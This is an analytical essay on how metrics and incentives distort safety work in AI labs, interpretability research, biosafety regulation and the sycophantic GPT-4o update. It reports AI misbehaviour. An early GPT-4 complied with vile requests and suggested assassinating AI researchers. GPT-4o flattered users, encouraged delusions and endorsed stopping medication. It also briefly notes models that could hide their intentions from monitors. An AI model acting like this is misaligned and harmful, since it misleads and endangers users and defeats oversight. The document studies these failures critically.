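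Guest and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 as an example of how the two effects can differ. OpenAI first trained it to be as helpful as possible and only later to refuse harmful requests. An outside tester who used it between the two stages found that it tried to satisfy any request, however vile, and that it suggested assassinating named AI researchers when he posed as an opponent of AI. The first stage was a success by one standard of alignment, following the user's wishes. Guest and colleagues also warned of a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A funder who looked only at the improvement in alignment would count such work as progress.

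Applying this advice takes judgement because nobody has a measure of risk reduction to put into the ratio. The paper suggests consulting outside experts and having people argue against a proposed project before funding it. This is slower than comparing scores and leaves more room for favouritism.

### The case for proxies in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Until recently, many of them had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, each ideally matching a concept a person would recognise. They usually judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity and how few features it needed at a time. Both measures are easy to calculate, but neither shows whether the method is useful.

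In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in the training data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple statistical classifier working on the model's raw activity did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

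By the end of the year the team had made this a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers should work back from a concrete safety goal to a "proxy task" that gives them measurable feedback. Its main reason was that people easily fool themselves into thinking they have understood a model. It allowed open-ended exploration if researchers set a time limit and then tested their findings.

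Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that the field had been making steady progress, for instance by finding increasingly simple circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given behaviour) while checking that they really do account for the behaviour. So he also uses measures of progress, and the disagreement is largely about which measures will matter for future systems. A classifier that catches today's harmful requests may not help against a model that has learned to hide its intentions, and a task built from today's requests would not reveal this weakness. But without practical tests, the DeepMind team might have spent several more years improving autoencoders that a simpler method could beat.

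The team has the stronger argument on autoencoders, where a practical proxy showed the weakness of two convenient ones. It also used the task mainly to learn, so there was little pressure to raise the score. That pressure would grow if promotions came to depend on proxy tasks. Slower work on understanding would then be like *b* in the example, and the time limit on exploration would make that work easier to displace.

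### Dangerous results in biology

In biology, the countable output can itself be the hazard. A scientist who discovers how to make a virus spread more easily can publish the method and gain citations, invitations and a stronger case for the next grant, but has nothing to put on a CV if they withhold it. If nobody misuses the method, nobody can tell whether withholding it mattered. Another laboratory may also publish the same result, in which case the cautious scientist loses the credit and the information gets out anyway.

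In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked them to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publication, and *Nature* and *Science* published the papers that year. The scientists received the usual rewards for a major finding, but that doesn't show they published for that reason. They argued that people monitoring wild flu viruses needed to know which mutations to look for. Publication can reduce risk as well as raise it, so rewarding scientists for withholding results in every case would also be a mistake.

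The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, described the imbalance in a proposal that grew out of a paper it commissioned in 2018. According to NTI, academic researchers gain prestige from publishing and have few incentives to hold back dangerous information. It said private laboratories and companies that make DNA to order put profit, intellectual property and innovation first, and have little structural reason to invest in biosecurity beyond protecting their reputation and secrets. NTI did not measure how often such incentives had led anyone to publish something dangerous.

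NTI proposed giving researchers credit for caution through a seal of approval, an award or a pledge. The seal would be the strongest of these, because journals, funders, DNA suppliers and organisations that share pathogen samples could give it to researchers who followed agreed practices and refuse materials or services to those without it. The practices included assessing the risks before a potentially dangerous experiment and considering the hazard before publishing. NTI wanted to begin with a pilot at one or two organisations, in synthetic biology and virology.

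In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the seal would attach a reward to *b*, but only to the visible part of it. A journal can check that an author has written a risk assessment much more easily than it can judge the assessment's quality, and it cannot know about papers that cautious scientists never sent. A seal would therefore reward people for considering whether to publish, but not for deciding against it. An award could in principle honour someone for withholding a result, although publicising the decision might alert others that there was something to find.

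### What staff inside technology companies describe

Metrics come up often in interviews with people who do ethics and safety work inside companies. Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many did this work on top of their official jobs, and their companies' performance measures gave them little credit for it.

Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees had trouble getting attention in companies organised around product launches, and found ethics hard to quantify when their companies measured success in numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Some interviewees took considerable personal risks by raising concerns. The paper describes a gap between company policy, daily practice and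 results, which sociologists call decoupling.

These interview studies are good evidence of how the incentives feel to people who face them. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the samples are small and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. Most interviewees worked on issues such as bias and privacy, not catastrophic risk, at a time when few companies had large teams devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. The interviews also do not show that the way a company assessed its staff made a product less safe. Testing that would require comparing similar teams under different pay rules, and no company seems to have allowed it.

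### Anthropic's shares and its mission

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a stated commitment to safety, and the company went public in November 2026. Its October prospectus describes in unusual detail how it rewards its staff. *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, in International Business Times, reports that holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, about $73 billion of it available immediately. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* cites a New York Times calculation that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once the award vests.

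Nobody outside the company knows how the wealth is distributed, because the filing does not list individual holdings. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, used a model to estimate that 96% of the roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million each. Another firm, Sacra, used a model with a lower company valuation to estimate that about 2,800 current and former staff have at least $1 million in vested equity. At the offering price, the average stake is roughly $44 million, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $440,000 on paper.

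Unlike the bonus in the example, equity gives a researcher little reason to prefer one daily task to another, because she can hardly move the share price by working harder. It matters more when she has to decide whether to delay a release, report an embarrassing result or resign in protest. Equity does give staff a reason to avoid scandals and accidents that would hurt the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and a catastrophe could do far more harm than that to everyone else.

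Anthropic acknowledged several of these tensions in the filing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a draft warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The Greek outlet newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic listed competition, senior departures and rapid growth as pressures that could pull it away from its mission and so damage its culture. A columnist noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the company gave no assurance that it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Companies list risks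 partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so these passages show that Anthropic's lawyers had thought about the conflict, but not that the conflict has changed a decision.

Ordinary shareholders have little power to force such a change because the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most corporate matters. Financial pressure would more likely come from the company's need for capital, from its staff, or from the founders' own stakes, which Weinberg values at more than $20 billion each.

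Anthropic has tried to select people who would resist this pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about keeping employees committed to the mission when they stand to make so much money. Interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reporting by Fortune and Axios. Candidates who want the job can guess the right answer, so their answers are probably weaker evidence of commitment than what employees do with their shares.

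Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds to the shares they pledge to charity. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Employees' votes on certain special matters are almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

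Employees who give shares away gain less personally from a high share price, but they still have reason to care about it. For a long-serving employee, each pledged share sends four to charity, so someone who cares a great deal about the charity may have more reason to want a high price than someone who plans to buy a house. The donations could also affect researchers elsewhere. UA.News, citing TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, reports that much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Some of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic may then have budgets that depend on its share price. That is a reason to watch how they behave, though no evidence yet shows that any of them has softened a judgement.

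Amodei has replied to critics by listing decisions that he considers costly to the company, and thezvi reproduces the list. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its filters against biological misuse block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei gave no figures for the lost revenue, but thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial and thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of the decisions. The decisions count against the idea that employees' and founders' shares determine everything the company does, but they don't show what it would have done if the shares had been worth less.

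Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Very few people had left Anthropic before the listing. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that the prospect of missing out on so much money had certainly deterred employees from leaving, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. That could explain the low departure rate, but employees may also have stayed because they believed in the mission or enjoyed the work.

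The rules for selling shares may help separate these explanations. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. If money has kept people quiet, public criticism from current and former staff should increase as they sell. An increase in resignations alone would be harder to interpret, since people who have just become rich often leave for other reasons.

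## When completing the procedure replaces reducing the risk

Much safety work consists of procedures, such as keeping training records, writing risk assessments and preparing for inspections. People adopted these procedures because they expected them to prevent harm. But staff can go on completing a procedure long after it has stopped helping, or without anyone having checked whether it ever helped. They don't need a bonus to do this, because completing the procedure is already their job.

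### Rules that become ends in themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described one version of the problem, which became known as goal displacement, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and makes their promotions and pensions depend on doing so. They gradually come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them in situations the rule-makers never imagined. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though the expedition was American and he had travelled on an American ship.

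*Institutionalized Organizations* (John Meyer and Brian Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt formal policies largely because regulators, funders and the public expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. When a policy gets in the way, staff work around it and managers avoid looking too closely, a pattern called decoupling.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, it does what the policy requires, but this has little effect on the goal. They thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common as outside monitoring increased, because monitoring makes policies harder to ignore without making them more effective.

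In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become "rituals of verification", which reassure people however good or bad the underlying work is. Auditors often cannot observe the thing they have to vouch for, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, which mostly means its records. The organisation then puts effort into being easy to audit.

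Drew Rae and David Provan brought these ideas to industrial safety in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). Safety work is whatever people do in the name of safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well protected people are while doing dangerous work. Rae and Provan pointed out that safety work also reassures managers and satisfies regulators, so organisations have reasons to keep doing it even if it protects nobody.

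Suppose that a laboratory must train all its staff every year to deal with spills. Each of these problems could affect the training:

| Problem | What happens at the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | Staff sign the attendance sheet and skip the training |
| Means–ends decoupling | Everyone attends, but the course covers spills that this laboratory never has |
| Goal displacement | The safety officer spends so long chasing signatures that she no longer watches anyone work |
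| Audit as ritual | An inspector finds the training log complete, and everyone concludes that staff can handle a spill |

The log shows 100% attendance in all four cases, as it would at a laboratory where the training works. Stricter attendance checks would fix only the first problem. Someone would have to watch staff clean up a mock spill to discover the second.

### How the Select Agent Program registers and inspects

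The Federal Select Agent Program is a useful case for studying these problems because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined it in detail. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the programme began as a security measure in 1996, when Congress ordered controls on the transfer of dangerous pathogens after someone in the United States unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possesses or uses such pathogens.

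Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to animals and plants. In March 2017 the list had 66 agents and toxins. A few months earlier, 276 laboratories were registered, 238 of them with CDC.

To register, a laboratory must name an official responsible for compliance and write security and biosafety plans, and the FBI vets its staff. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The programme's policy is to inspect again at least once between renewals, and it aims for yearly visits to laboratories with the highest biosafety level. In February 2017 it decided to make all inspections between renewals unannounced.

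Inspectors work through checklists drawn from the regulations, a federal biosafety manual and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They read plans and records, look around the laboratory and interview staff. One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one may take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks. GAO interviewed representatives of 18 laboratories, and most thought the inspections were thorough and generally fair.

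### Vials, locks and nicknames

GAO also held a two-day meeting of 18 experts in fields such as microbiology, nuclear safety and airline safety. Many of them objected to the time that inspectors spent counting vials and checking inventory records. A thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count. Some laboratory representatives complained about slow checks of whether names matched across records, such as "Rob" in one and "Robert" in another.

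If the experts are right, vial counts are a case of means–ends decoupling, in which inspectors follow the procedure but it does little to prevent theft. The programme had received no reports of theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003, but that could be true whether or not the counts work. Counting might deter a careless thief, but it is unlikely to turn up material that nobody ever listed, such as the decades-old smallpox vials that NIH found in a campus storage room in 2014.

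The serious incidents of those years were accidents. Several experts said the programme had paid too little attention to whether laboratories' procedures were safe and effective, and some thought this had contributed to accidental releases in 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that checking procedures was the laboratories' responsibility.

Senior APHIS officials gave GAO two reasons for the emphasis on security. Their mandate was to focus on security, and they worried about losing sight of it. It was also much easier to check that a door had a lock than that staff were carrying out their procedures safely. A theory about proxies would predict the second reason, but the first is probably more important. British and Canadian regulators presumably find safe practice just as hard to measure, yet they concentrate on biosafety, because accidents led those countries to regulate laboratories. Ease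 of checking may still explain why, within security, inspectors spent so long on vials and names. Since Congress had set security as the goal, the emphasis on it was not goal displacement in Merton's sense.

GAO's main criticism was that the programme had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. The programme scored whole laboratories on factors such as past inspection findings, but without a ranking of activities by risk, it could not tell whether inspectors should spend less time counting vials and more time watching people work.

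### Incidents with no box on the form

Laboratories often need to inactivate a pathogen, which means making it harmless while keeping it intact enough to study. If inactivation fails unnoticed, staff may handle or ship a live pathogen they believe is dead, as a US military laboratory did with anthrax for 12 years. The Select Agent Program counted 10 incidents of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more and concluded that the true total was unknown.

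One key reason was that the programme's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify such incidents. Staff could report a release without recording that an inactivation procedure had failed, so the programme could not tell how often this happened or why. It therefore had little information to base guidance on, and laboratories disagreed about what counted as a properly tested method.

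The forms were also vague about severity. An internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that the word "release" covered both a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and a possible escape of anthrax spores into the community. A count of releases would have been a poor measure of danger, even if laboratories had reported every one.

All of this could have happened without anyone putting procedure ahead of safety. The programme may not have known about the problem, since it added "inactivation failure" to the form in November 2017, about 15 months after GAO published its findings.

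### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

Both CDC and APHIS own laboratories that the programme regulates. To reduce the conflict of interest, they agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year, including one at a laboratory of its own. Its officials told GAO they had overlooked the change, and the programme had no process for making sure anyone followed it.

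This was policy–practice decoupling, apparently through carelessness. In December 2017 the agencies adopted a joint procedure and began checking before each inspection who would lead it. But the new procedure requires CDC to lead only at laboratories owned by APHIS, rather than at every laboratory owned by the Department of Agriculture. The agencies therefore closed part of the gap by changing the policy to fit the practice.

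The programme's position inside the two agencies also had advantages. Inspectors could ask the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and the programme could respond quickly to an emergency. The inspectors shared a chain of command with only one complex of the agencies' laboratories, which CDC inspected.

### The 30-day target

The programme aims to send a laboratory its inspection report within 30 days. The CDC review, which the agency's director ordered in summer 2015, found that about 20–30% of reports were late. It recommended that the programme routinely analyse the delays and publish its performance each year. It also recommended analysing which inspection findings were associated with risk.

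CDC started to analyse delays in 2016. It found that 36% of reports had been late in 2015 and 27% in 2016, when the slowest took 224 working days. When GAO reported in 2017, the programme had not yet done the risk analysis. Officials said they lacked adequate tools and were waiting for a new database.

The programme may have cared more about punctual reports than about danger, but other explanations fit the order of events at least as well. Only one of the review's ten recommendations concerned timeliness, while five others concerned risk or severity. CDC could measure delays with little more than two dates for each inspection, but analysing risk required data that the programme could not yet search properly. Delays also matter for safety, because a laboratory that is waiting for its report may leave a fault unrepaired.

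Neither CDC nor GAO reported that inspectors wrote thinner reports or toned down serious findings to meet the deadline, which would be better evidence of goal displacement. The target does create some temptation to do so, because dealing with severe violations was one cause of late reports. The pressure to finish on time is therefore greatest where inspectors have found the most serious problems.

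Approving changes to a laboratory's registration had no target and took even longer. The programme did not routinely track approval times, but laboratories told GAO that major changes could take a year or more. One said it had lost a grant as a result. Approvals resemble the neglected task in Holmström and Milgrom's model, but nobody knows whether they were faster before the programme began monitoring its inspection reports. Inspectors had heavy workloads and often travelled for 30% to 50% of their time, which could explain the delays in both reports and approvals.

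### Risks that no agency has a tool for

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly in a 2026 briefing paper that each part of the US biosecurity system recognises only the dangers its existing tools can address. It called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. NIH's biosafety rules bind only institutions that receive federal money, so they miss a growing share of research. Export controls do not address dangers that are not exportable items. The Select Agent Program regulates a short list of pathogens, which the Federation said encourages scientists to think they need not worry about security if their organism is not on the list.

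The missing inactivation failures are a small example of the same problem, since an incident is hard to see when the form has no category for it. But the Federation did not measure how many scientists reason the way it describes. Some gaps in oversight also come from the law, because an agency cannot regulate a private laboratory unless Congress has given it the power. The Federation accepts that officials are doing their jobs faithfully and blames the design of the system.

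Its remedy is a consolidated body that would identify dangers first and then choose or invent the tools to address them. The body would cover private research, test new rules before applying them widely and revise them regularly. The Federation wants the people who identify dangers to be structurally separate from the choice of tools, presumably because such a body would soon develop favourite tools of its own. Britain and Canada already regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens and activities in laboratories, rather than a short list, although GAO did not establish whether they have fewer accidents.

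### Biosafety as paperwork

*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) describes the problem from inside institutions. It draws on workshops, a national survey of biosafety professionals, and a two-day meeting in Arizona in March 2026.

They argue that the rules are ambiguous and unstable, so a university that has to interpret them knows that a regulator may later judge its decision by a stricter reading. It therefore chooses the option it can best defend, and scientists describe their work in terms that fit the policy's categories. Outside reviewers, who cannot see the laboratory, respond to a concern by asking for more documentation, which the laboratory supplies without changing how it does its experiments. Much of the risk arises between approvals and inspections, as staff leave, equipment changes and experiments grow.

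Gillum and Vogel also found that biosafety staff sometimes softened or withheld concerns for fear of seeming obstructive. They wanted these staff to have more authority, including the power to stop dangerous work, and to take part earlier in designing research and policy, without any reduction in oversight.

Gillum and Vogel's account is plausible, and it explains how people acting in good faith can produce means–ends decoupling. But it mainly reports what practitioners believe, and practitioners have an interest in gaining authority. Gillum and Vogel complain that there is no clear evidence that overlapping reviews improve safety, but they offer no such evidence for relying more on professional judgement. If institutions behave defensively because the rules are vague, clearer rules might help as much as giving practitioners more discretion.

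### The case for lists and checklists

A list is easy to enforce because a laboratory either holds a registered stock of a listed bacterium or it does not. By contrast, lawyers can argue for years about whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", one of the phrases Gillum and Vogel consider ambiguous. Even they credit compliance rules with promoting accountability and consistent standards.

Checklists also make inspections comparable. CDC's review reported complaints that inspectors differed in skill and approach, and several laboratories told GAO that some inspectors had treated their own ideas of good practice as legal requirements. The review's first recommendation was to identify the items that inspectors could record as numbers. The risk analysis critics want would depend on such records, because nobody can find patterns across 276 laboratories if each inspector records different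 things.

Checklists are also cheaper, since an inspector needs less expertise to do useful work with one. For a time, APHIS had so few specialists that it asked a security expert to inspect ventilation systems as well. A checklist would have helped him, although not as much as training in ventilation would have.

The strongest argument against discretion is that powerful organisations can exploit it. The programme referred inactivation failures at various laboratories for further investigation, but GAO found that it did not refer two 2014 incidents at the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department. Two cases do not prove favouritism, but the programme had no consistent written criteria for referrals, so it could not easily have shown that it was being fair. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also lists regulatory capture, in which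 a regulator comes to serve those it regulates, among the risks in regulating companies that make DNA to order.

Surgery provides better evidence on whether checklists work. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied Ontario after it required its hospitals to use checklists. Hospitals reported using them in more than nine operations out of ten, but the death rate only went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. Surgery in Ontario may already have been safe enough that checklists could add little, or staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were meant to prompt. Reported checklist use would look the same in either case.

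Checklists probably work best when the right action is known and easy to observe, such as locking a freezer. They are a poor way to judge whether someone is handling an infected animal safely. An inspector could use a checklist for the freezer and spend the time saved watching how staff handle infected animals.

### What GAO's recommendations changed

GAO's follow-up records list all the recommendations from both reports as implemented. After the 2016 report, the agencies defined inactivation consistently, issued guidance on testing inactivation methods and revised their reporting forms. In September 2017 the programme wrote down criteria for when to refer a violation for investigation, which should make it harder to treat a parent department leniently.

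GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) made 11 recommendations, which led to an outside review of the programme's independence. That review was complete by March 2019 and made eight further recommendations. The programme also created joint training courses for inspectors, and an official said that an independent board would regularly assess the risks posed by the programme's structure.

The programme's response to GAO's main criticism was less convincing. GAO had asked it to identify which laboratory activities carried the highest risks and to direct inspections at them. By September 2020 the programme was instead setting priorities with two scores for each laboratory, one based on factors such as its size and the agents it registers, and the other on its past compliance problems. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. The scores help the programme decide which laboratories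 to visit, but not what inspectors should look at there. A laboratory with excellent records and sloppy habits at the bench could also receive a good compliance score.

A closed recommendation is an output and does not show that accidents became rarer. Even the number of reported accidents would be hard to interpret, because a rise in reported inactivation failures after November 2017 might mean only that the new form led people to report more of them.

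### US biosafety reform in late 2026

The current reforms involve the same choice between precise rules and judgement. On 28 July 2026 the Trump administration published a policy on high-risk biological research. It prohibits seven categories of dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful). Cases that do not clearly fall into a category will get individual review. Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research, welcomed this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no list can cover everything biologists might do.

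Other scientists, even some who favour tighter regulation, feared that the rules' vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective, defined criteria. Such criteria would reduce the defensive guesswork that Gillum and Vogel describe, but would also make it easier for scientists to design experiments that fall just outside the definition.

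A second policy, on companies that sell synthetic DNA, followed on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen customers and every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution can lose its funding over violations and become ineligible for up to five years.

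The previous framework, from 2024, relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and try to get past it, as an attacker would. This tests whether screening stops dangerous orders, so it could reveal means–ends decoupling that a review of suppliers' paperwork would miss. However, NIST's work depends on funding, and the policy does not require suppliers to screen orders from privately funded customers.

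Closing that gap would take legislation. The main proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by companies that make genes to order. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and policies.

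The bill would also require an assessment of how federal agencies divide responsibility for biosecurity and a plan to fill the gaps. The White House would have 90 days for the assessment, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists, which published the article, hopes the assessment and plan will lead to the consolidated body it wants, though the bill would not create one directly. The executive branch could carry out the plan only within existing law, so it could not use the plan to extend the Select Agent Program to research that Congress has not put under the program's control.

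By mid-November 2026 Congress had passed neither this bill nor its counterpart in the House of Representatives, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill.

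## When a product metric overrules a safety judgement

Before releasing a new version of a model, companies that sell AI can measure within days whether users prefer it, while the staff who test it by hand may have only an impression that something is wrong. Managers who go with the number may do so because it is easier to defend, even when it is poor evidence about the danger. Laboratory inspectors, by contrast, have no sales figures to weigh against a worry about how someone handles an infected animal.

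### Why the number tends to win

A manager who delays a release because a tester is uneasy must explain the delay to colleagues who can see the good test results. If the delay prevents harm, nothing happens, and the delay looks like a waste of time. A manager who releases the product and turns out to be wrong can at least point to the test results.

Here, somebody noticed the danger, but managers gave the observation too little weight. This differs from greed, where managers believe the warning and go ahead for the money, and from a badly designed test that misses a danger nobody has noticed. The three can overlap, since a company that profits from usage has little reason to question a rise in it.

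A vague warning can deserve a lot of weight. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault in how the model treats people. Testers say that something feels wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. A trial with users goes well for 80% of updates, whether or not they have the fault. The trial then provides no evidence about the fault, but a warning from the testers raises its probability from 5% to

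(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 24%

A short delay that would reveal the fault is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update would do more than about four times as much harm as waiting. If users enjoy the fault, a good trial is evidence that the update is faulty. For example, if trials go well for 90% of faulty updates and 70% of sound ones, the probability that an update is faulty after a warning and a good trial is 29%.

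But if testers complain about half of all sound updates, their warning raises the probability that an update is unsound only to about 6%, and managers are right to discount it. A company can learn how reliable its testers are only by recording their verdicts and checking them against what happened later.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented conflict of this kind concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company trained, tested and released a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the same events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

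In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers had until then cared about whether their demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked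 beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right.

Engineers made many versions of the model and narrowed them down using offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, though, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a release.

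The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's decision-makers considered whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions, even though its evaluations and A/B results were good. They launched it because the users in the trial had liked it.

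The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away. The chatbot said that a café selling soggy cereal had potential, and Fortune reported that it had encouraged someone who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious examples, including supporting a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

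### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers warn about? | Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
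| What was good about the trial? | Users liked the model | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| What went wrong in training? | Several changes combined, probably including the new feedback signal | OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked |
| What did users get after the rollback? | An earlier version with more balanced responses | A version from March, called GG, which was also sycophantic |

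The disagreement about the testers matters most because it concerns whether OpenAI overrode a specific warning or a vague one. Both sides had reason to remember the warning in their own favour, the company as vague and employees as correct. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal feedback.

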